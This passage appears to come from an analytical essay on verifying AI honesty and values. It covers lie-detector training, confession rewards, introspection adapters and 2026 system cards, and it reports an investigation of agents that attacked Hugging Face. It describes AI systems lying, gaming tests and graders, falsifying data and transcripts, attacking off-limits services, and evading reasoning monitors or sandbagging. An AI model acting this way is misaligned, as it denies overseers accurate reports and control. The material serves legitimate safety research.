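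Penalizing models for drifting too far from a reference model also reduced deception. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, models trained with GRPO deceived users up to 95% of the time when the penalty was weak or absent, and as little as 25% of the time when it was strong.

Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training methods like DPO, a strong penalty, and a separate monitor that developers never use in training. These conditions can be hard to meet. In their experiment, raising the share of lies caught from about 68% to about 91% also raised false alarms from 0.1% to 1% of honest answers, and someone has to review each alarm. A strong penalty may also be impractical for the most advanced models, whose developers increasingly use weak penalties.

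It isn't clear that current detectors are good enough. The best detector that didn't read the model's reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 on the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie. At that score, a detector that caught 90% of lies would also flag 60% of honest answers.

The experiment may understate the problem, because the detector read the activations of the original model as that model processed each answer, not those of the model in training. The trained model could therefore evade the detector only by changing what it wrote. If developers trained a model against a detector that read the model's own activations, the model might learn to change those too.

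### Rewarding confessions separately

OpenAI has tried to remove the motive to lie. In December 2025 it described a method called "confessions", which Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues had tested on GPT-5 Thinking. After answering a request, the model gets a second message with instructions to report on its answer. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025), the report lists what the answer was supposed to achieve, whether it did, and anything uncertain. Another model scores the report for completeness and accuracy.

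Suppose the coding assistant can't fix a bug, so it writes the expected test results into the code. If one score covered everything it said, admitting this would lower its score. Under OpenAI's design, the report can't change the answer's score, so the assistant keeps any reward it got from the trick and can get more only by describing the trick accurately.

OpenAI ran 12 evaluations designed to provoke misbehavior. In 11 of them, the model confessed at least half the times it misbehaved, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. eWeek reports that on average the model misbehaved and failed to confess about 4.4% of the time. That figure depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how often it confesses. If it broke the rules in 9% of its answers, 4.4% would mean it failed to confess about half its violations.

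The results for hallucination, where a model makes up facts, are more detailed:

| What the model did | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Did not hallucinate, did not confess | 42.2% |
| Hallucinated and confessed | 39.2% |
| Did not hallucinate but confessed anyway | 11% |
| Hallucinated and did not confess | 2.9% |

The shares add up to only 95.3%, so figures calculated from them are approximate. The model admitted about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed after about a fifth of its accurate answers. Roughly 78% of its confessions were true.

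In another experiment, a weaker model graded both the answers and the confessions. GPT-5 Thinking learned to exploit the weak grader, so its answers seemed to improve while they got worse. It could have exploited the grader on confessions too, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting what it had done was the easiest way to earn a good score for them.

This is some of the best evidence that honesty can be easier to train than good behavior. The theorem about evaluation simulators does not establish how often training produces them. Here, the model mostly told the truth even though the evaluator was easy to fool.

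But the grader could read the answer the confession was about, and an admission is often easy to check against the answer. Nobody could check a confession about the model's long-term aims this way. OpenAI described the work as a proof of concept, and it was fairly small.

Rewarding confessions separately also removes only the motive to lie that comes from the score. A model with goals that extend past training might expect a confession to lead its developers to retrain it, which would give it a reason to lie even if confessing did not lower its reward.

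OpenAI attributed most of the failed confessions to confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't recognized. This explanation may be right, but it is itself a claim about what the model believed.

### Keeping a model honest through further training

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a method that puts an honest reporting persona in a detachable adapter. The adapter is inactive while the model does its ordinary work, so training the persona can't make that work worse. Confession training, by contrast, changes the weights the model uses for everything.

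Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied what happens to honest reporting when training doesn't reward it. They used a puzzle in which a model must combine four given numbers to reach a target number. They taught a small Qwen model to report when its attempt had failed. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions, and repeated this 20 times with different random seeds.

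The 20 models solved similar shares of the puzzle problems, between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. When the researchers changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which altered tiny rounding errors, the share admitted still ranged from 19% to 85%.

This also happened with a habit unrelated to honesty. When the researchers taught models to say "Thanks for the question" without tying the phrase to any cue, how often the models said it after further training ranged from 0 to 90%. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to say it, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Reporting habits seem to drift if training doesn't specify them, which is a reason to reward confessions explicitly.

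Feng and colleagues made reporting more consistent by penalizing the model for drifting from its starting point when it failed, though this made the smallest models worse at the puzzle. Most of their models had one or two billion parameters. Larger ones also varied in how often they reported failure, but their success at the puzzle varied more too. The results suggest that an honesty test applies only to the model tested, so a developer who retrains the coding assistant, even by the same method, would have to test it again.

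### Training models to describe what they have learned

A confession covers the model's latest answer, whereas introspection adapters are meant to make a model describe its general behavior, which would be more useful to someone investigating its values. Shenoy and colleagues made several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B and planted a known behavior in each, such as playing down fire risks or adding mistakes when asked to correct spelling. They trained a single adapter across these copies so that each copy, with the adapter attached, would describe its own behavior when asked. They then attached it to models with other behaviors. On AuditBench, the agent using it succeeded 59% of the time, about the same as with the best earlier tool. The table gives its other results.

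| Models tested | Result with the adapter |
|---|---|
| Nine models trained to comply with harmful requests written in code | An automated summary of the answers named the behavior 57.8% of the time |
| Copy of the model from the 2025 auditing game | Admitted 16 of 52 behaviors, compared with 2 without the adapter |
| Two models trained to underperform on tests | 33.0% of answers mentioned underperforming, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models without that behavior |

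The last result is notable because ten other methods had failed to identify these two models reliably. But the adapter described their behavior only loosely, and in the auditing-game model it revealed many habits but not the goal behind them.

The adapter's main weakness is false confessions. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to a model with none of the behaviors the adapter had been trained on, the model tended to claim some of them anyway. This was worst with the original Llama. Developers would most want to question the original model, because they know what further training they have given its copies but not what goals the original may have picked up.

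The researchers tested whether an adapter can reveal behavior that was there from the start by training one on copies of a model that already had a hidden behavior. With the adapter, the model described that behavior in 8% to 10% of its answers, compared with 22% to 26% when the behavior was added afterward and 0% without an adapter.

The adapters seem to draw on information that the models already have. In a smaller model, adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations of one layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. A change that small could hardly have contained the descriptions themselves. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that the adapters produce introspection in the strict sense, where a model can learn things about itself that its training data wouldn't show.

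### Asking an honest model about its goals

Suppose developers solved all these problems and could certify that the coding assistant states only what it believes. The programmer could then ask, "Would you ever hide a failing test from me?" If it said yes, she would know to supervise it. If it said no, she might conclude that its values were good, at least in this respect, without observing it in every situation.

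In the notation of *Truthful AI*, the argument needs two steps:

states(S) ⇒ believes(S) ⇒ is_true(S).

If an assistant certified as honest says it would never hide a failing test, the programmer learns only that it believes this. To rely on the answer, the programmer also has to know that the belief is true.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a model must be aware of the most dangerous goals to pursue them, so its honest answers would reveal those goals even if they missed many unconscious habits. This seems right for some goals.

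One experiment supports the idea that honesty learned on simple questions carries over to questions about goals. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them when asked. The models also became willing to admit that they were pursuing a hidden objective. By interrogating them, the researchers detected these objectives almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no missed objectives and no false accusations. Interrogating the original model gave an F1 score of 0 because it lied.

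But the researchers had given these models their objectives in the instructions, so a model could find out what it was trying to do by reading the conversation. Goals that come from training aren't written anywhere the model can read. When Anthropic trained its models to be more honest, the improvement was smallest for the model whose hidden objective came from training.

### What models know about themselves

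Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how well models can predict their own behavior. They used nine sets of tests, covering behaviors such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving in to users who are wrong. They recorded how often each of 12 models misbehaved in different situations and asked each model to predict its own rates. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

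More information improved the models' predictions of their own behavior, but the improvement did not come from self-knowledge. When a model was given the exact test questions, the correlation between its predictions and its behavior rose to 0.24. When it instead predicted how "capable AI agents in general" would behave, the correlation with its own behavior was slightly higher, at 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves matched the model's behavior better still, at 0.35. Larger models were more accurate about how AI assistants behave, but no better at predicting how they differed from other assistants.

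In the tests where models acted as agents under a company's policy, most of the measurable variation was specific to each model. So there was something to know, and the poor results must have another cause.

The models also described themselves too favorably. Their estimates of their own harmful behavior were about 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. Some of this could be lying, which verified honesty would remove. But verified honesty wouldn't correct a model that sincerely thought too well of itself, or give a model knowledge it didn't have.

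Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of their own behavior. The training improved some narrow predictions but changed the behavior, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before it.

These tests measured rates of behavior, and a model might be able to describe its goals accurately without being able to predict how often it will act on them. They also covered ordinary tendencies, whereas the adapters detected behaviors that researchers had trained into the models. A model may more easily detect a strong, specific behavior in itself.

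Models can follow rules without being able to list them. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) reports on a small Llama model trained to follow five constraints when writing recipes. The model followed them and could answer direct questions about them, but it failed when asked to list them. Someone investigating a model's values may have to start by asking for a list, because she doesn't yet know which goals to ask about.

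### False confessions

A model's confessions can also make it look worse than it is. The ordinary Llama 3.3 70B wrongly confessed on 4 of the 22 audit questions that Cooney and colleagues asked. It said it had a hidden objective but denied having a secret one, which suggests it was responding to the wording and not to anything it knew about itself. A copy trained to exploit reward models denied having that planted goal in most of its answers about it, perhaps because its training had taught it to conceal the goal, but it falsely confessed to wanting to take over the world.

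False confessions are much more common in some models than others. When asked about four AuditBench behaviors they didn't have, the ordinary Llama confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, and two newer Qwen models confessed 0% to 2.5% of the time. The Qwen rates are encouraging, but a model that always answered no would never confess falsely, so these results don't show that the Qwen models would recognize a goal they did have.

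Suppose one model in 20 has a hidden goal and always admits it when asked. If the other 19 falsely confess 20% of the time, the share of confessions that are true is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 21%.

If they falsely confess 2.5% of the time, the share is about 68%. Even if guilty models were perfectly honest and knew their own goals, an auditor would have to investigate each confession by other means.

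A detailed confession isn't necessarily true either. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* includes a specific, dangerous-sounding confession from a control model with no planted behavior. The goals it described, such as keeping users engaged and collecting data, depended largely on what the model was asked. Among models with planted behaviors, confession rates varied greatly with the behavior and the wording of the question.

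### Whether training pressure harms value audits too

Developers could also train a model on the results of value audits, for example by penalizing the coding assistant whenever an auditor catches it writing expected answers into its code. The assistant might stop, or it might learn to do this only when auditors are unlikely to notice. The lie-detector experiment created similar incentives and a similar danger. Training the AuditBench models not to confess made them harder to audit but did not remove the behavior auditors were looking for.

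Cundy and Gleave describe an earlier experiment in which Bowen Baker and colleagues penalized a model whenever a monitor detected a plan to cheat in its written reasoning. The model's reasoning changed to avoid detection. Auditors use written reasoning as evidence of what a model believes and what it wants, so this sort of training makes both harder to verify.

A model has to behave well while auditors are watching to pass an audit of its conduct, but a model that has learned to beat a lie detector can keep lying to users while the detector is running.

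In practice, training may also put more pressure on lie detectors than on audits. A probe takes little compute and can score millions of training answers automatically, whereas an audit takes longer and the auditor can change direction after learning more. This difference may shrink as companies automate their audits.

Honesty has one advantage over values, because developers can reward an honest report without rewarding the conduct it describes. It is hard to see how they could reward values separately from conduct. They would have to reward the model's choices, and a model with bad values can make good choices whenever it expects a reward for them.

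## What developers reported about honesty and misalignment in 2026

Developers release models without proof that the models are honest or a reliable test of their values. They usually publish the evidence they have in a system card, a document that describes a new model and the tests run on it. The 2026 cards include rates for particular kinds of false report and forbidden action. Nobody can measure how often a model has a dangerous goal, so developers compare the model with earlier ones or give a rating in words.

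### Counting false reports

OpenAI released its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* in September 2026 with Astra, the most capable model it had broadly deployed. Two of the card's tests compare what Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tell users. The first uses coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they tempt models to misreport, and counts final messages that mislead the user, for example by claiming actions the model didn't complete or checks it didn't run. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol's rate was about four times Astra's. The second uses tasks that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. It counts final messages that don't admit this, and Sol's rate was about ten times Astra's.

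These tests are fairly easy to score because someone can compare the model's message with a record, but neither test shows what the model believed. Like Samuel Bronston, a model that doesn't mention the missing search tool may have said nothing it believed was false.

OpenAI says these rates matter because a model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise, and because deceiving users is a plausible proxy for a general tendency to put finishing the task ahead of safety. Under the second reason, what a model says is evidence of its values, but an assistant could be truthful to its user and still break rules to get the work done.

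For the same card, Apollo Research ran a test of both honesty and values in which Astra labeled data for a simulated study of AI welfare. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. If the explanation had made no difference, the chance of all 17 cases falling in the 10,000 runs without it would be (1/3)^17, or about one in 129 million. The falsifications were therefore probably not random slips, because Astra's behavior depended on what it had read about the consequences. Astra may have cared about the harm, or it may have taken the explanation as a sign that somebody would check. In some follow-up questions, it repeated false claims to a human or withheld corrections.

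### Counting forbidden actions

Most of OpenAI's evidence that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol comes from tests of how the models behave. In several of these tests, OpenAI records whether the model tries to get around an obstacle. The table gives some of the results. The first three rows are for the highest reasoning effort. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

| What the test counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
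|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around a refusal by Codex's automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Looking for a way around a warning, such as an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking an off-limits service during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Obeying improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Harmful outcomes in workplace tasks, under the usual rules for asking the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |

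OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra can't have learned those specific tests. That makes the results better evidence that its good behavior carries over to new situations, though the tests cover only a few. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added to it that seeing no failures in these tests does not establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere.

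The broadest test simulated Astra's use inside OpenAI. Researchers took 54,218 real tasks that staff had given Codex, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had both models write a new one. Another model simulated the tools. A monitor graded each turn for misaligned behavior on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and level 4 covers acts that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

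Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. If the flags are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that reduction is about 30% to 69%. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Most categories of misbehavior were rarer for Astra than for Sol, but flags for searching for credentials were more common.

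Neither model received a level 4 flag. This result is the closest the test comes to a finding about hidden goals. According to OpenAI, the monitor has given level 4 only by mistake or in artificial cases made to test it. The lack of a flag therefore shows that the monitor detected no plan in these tasks, but there is no record of how often it would detect a real one.

The UK AI Security Institute found worse behavior in a simulated cybersecurity challenge where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they more explicitly ruled out using it, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Its methods included inventing identities to deceive the projects' developers. A test that checks only what a model tells its own user would miss this deception. Astra also often considered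 in its reasoning whether an action was in scope, then went ahead anyway, so an auditor who verified that it was honest about the rules would not have learned that it would break them.

### Anthropic's verbal grades

Anthropic grades the overall risk from a model's goals and conduct in words. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 both give this grade in their opening summaries. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review on LessWrong, quotes the grade for an earlier model, and *Section 4a*, an online summary, covers Claude Mythos Preview.

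| Model | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Best-aligned model so far, but probably the greatest alignment-related risk so far |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Very low risk, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| Claude Fable 5 | Very low risk |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low risk, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| Claude Opus 5 | No new concerning alignment properties |

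A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, so the risk can rise even as misbehavior becomes rarer. A rate of false reports doesn't measure this difference in damage, because it counts a lie about a small bug the same as a lie that hides sabotage.

The summary of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at first described the risk as "low", and Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on June 25 to match a later section of the card. A grade like this is harder for outsiders to check than a rate, which anyone with the data can recalculate. They have to judge whether Anthropic's reasons support the grade.

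*GPT-6 Astra*, another LessWrong review, objects to both companies' methods, arguing that counts from tests of everyday use can't support general claims about alignment. That seems right if the counts are the only evidence. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also drew on pilot use, signs of cheating during training, an automated audit of behavior and outside testing. Weighing such different evidence takes judgment, and careful people could disagree.

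### Tests that the model recognizes

A low rate of misbehavior means less if the model knows it is being tested. In the simulated Codex tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. To check whether this explained Astra's better record, OpenAI removed every task in which either model mentioned a possible evaluation. Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. This check would miss cases in which a model suspected a test but didn't write that down.

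Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often in Apollo's own scenarios, in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar objection to OpenAI's own tests.

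OpenAI treats this as a problem of validity. It calls it "oversight gaming" when a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. To find these cases, OpenAI has another model read the reasoning and judge whether it led to the behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that this judgment doesn't establish causation. A model might mention the grader and then do what it would have done anyway.

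The same doubt can make a model look worse than it is. Astra often suspected, correctly, that the UK institute's cybersecurity challenge was simulated. If it attacks outsiders only when it knows they aren't real, the 12% is weak evidence of how it would treat real ones. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions. The institute was still running experiments to find out how much the suspicion mattered.

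### Establishing motive after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The misconduct was real, and investigators had to work out why it happened. OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate. They reported the results of six days' work at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

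The investigators' main records were more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other on an unauthorized message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their unedited reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which the investigators could not question because OpenAI had deactivated it.

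Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Many of these tasks were impossible. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, and could have submitted them for perfect scores, so a desire for a high score doesn't by itself explain the attack. But they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, though OpenAI was using no such grader. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it.

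Explaining the agents' attack on Hugging Face requires both a goal and a false belief. An investigator who knew only that the agents wanted to pass would have had no reason to expect them to attack Hugging Face for information about a grader that didn't exist. In this case, the record included the false belief because the agents had discussed it at length.

To check the motive, the investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 attackers who joined during the busiest hour and list the reasons each one gave.

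| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the first two reasons, since 97 + 89 − 100 = 86. The AI agents judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60, and solutions or earlier records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues say these two motives were often hard to tell apart and they had no time to inspect the classifications carefully. The list is more reliable evidence of what the agents had in mind than of which reason moved them.

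The investigators also found strong evidence that agents often recognized the attack as outside their task. One reasoned that it was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Ethical concerns sometimes limited what agents did. When one proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering. But when the investigators searched all the transcripts, they found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried.

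The evidence on deception was mixed. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, which all looked like small tests to the investigators. The agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer. The investigators found little reasoning about deceiving people, although some agents wrote innocent-sounding descriptions for harmful submissions to Hugging Face. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer would not read it, which makes that reasoning more credible.

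Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary. They think they had over 90% of the relevant activity on the message board, but it was far too much for three people to read, so they relied on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate the other models' motives. Nobody had certified Sol's honesty, and it was the model behind about 5% of the attackers. The analyst agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the analysis but aren't confident that they would have caught any.

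The agreed scope left out how training produced this behavior and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR thinks a full inquiry should cover both, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The second question is about values, and even an unusually well-documented motive for one attack doesn't answer it.

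### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct the agents' motives because the agents wrote down so much of their thinking. Astra's written reasoning may reveal less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, states that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, meaning that monitors are less able to detect its misbehavior. Its reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, and it has more control over what it writes there. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

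OpenAI tests monitorability by giving monitors different amounts of information. One sees only the reasoning, another sees only the actions and their results, and a third sees everything. OpenAI scores each monitor on recall, the share of misbehavior it catches. OpenAI uses the third kind to watch Astra in practice, and that monitor's score also fell significantly for most output lengths, according to the card as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

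Several changes seem to contribute. Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, so it has less need to put a plan into words. In one test, when told that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it wrote disproportionately less and sometimes escaped detection. When OpenAI instructed it to underperform on a test without being caught, it could do so. According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

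These results mostly show what Astra can do when told to evade monitors, not that it evades them on its own initiative. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a task inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that any evasion may be limited to tasks it can do without much written reasoning. OpenAI doesn't know why Astra's control over its reasoning increased. Since experiments like Bowen Baker's, the usual suspected cause has been direct pressure on the reasoning during training, but the company is fairly confident that it applied no significant pressure of this kind.

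The change weakens some evidence more than other evidence. Someone can still compare a coding report with the log, or see that Astra attacked an off-limits service, without reading its reasoning. The 53% drop in serious flags is more affected, because OpenAI judged misalignment in that simulation from the chain of thought. Suppose the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehavior but only 42% of Astra's. The true numbers would then be 73/0.9 and 34/0.42, both about 81, and Astra would be no better than Sol. A gap that large seems unlikely for highly destructive acts, which OpenAI says monitors can usually recognize from the actions alone. It seems more plausible for deliberate underperformance, which looks the same as a lack of ability.

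If a model stops writing down what it believes, an auditor can still show that its report was false, but she loses her best evidence that it was a lie, because the UK institute's best detector on models trained to lie was a judge that read their reasoning.

OpenAI justifies releasing Astra, a less monitorable model, partly with alignment tests in which it was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. This is partly circular, since one of the main results comes from reading the model's written reasoning. Tests that record actions avoid that problem, but a model that recognizes a test can pass it for the wrong reasons, and OpenAI also relies on the written reasoning to find out whether the model recognized the test.

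OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that don't rely only on the chain of thought. It is investigating ways to monitor a model's activations and to encourage readable reasoning through training without teaching models to hide things. It reports real uncertainty about whether these efforts will let it stay confident in monitoring as models become more capable.
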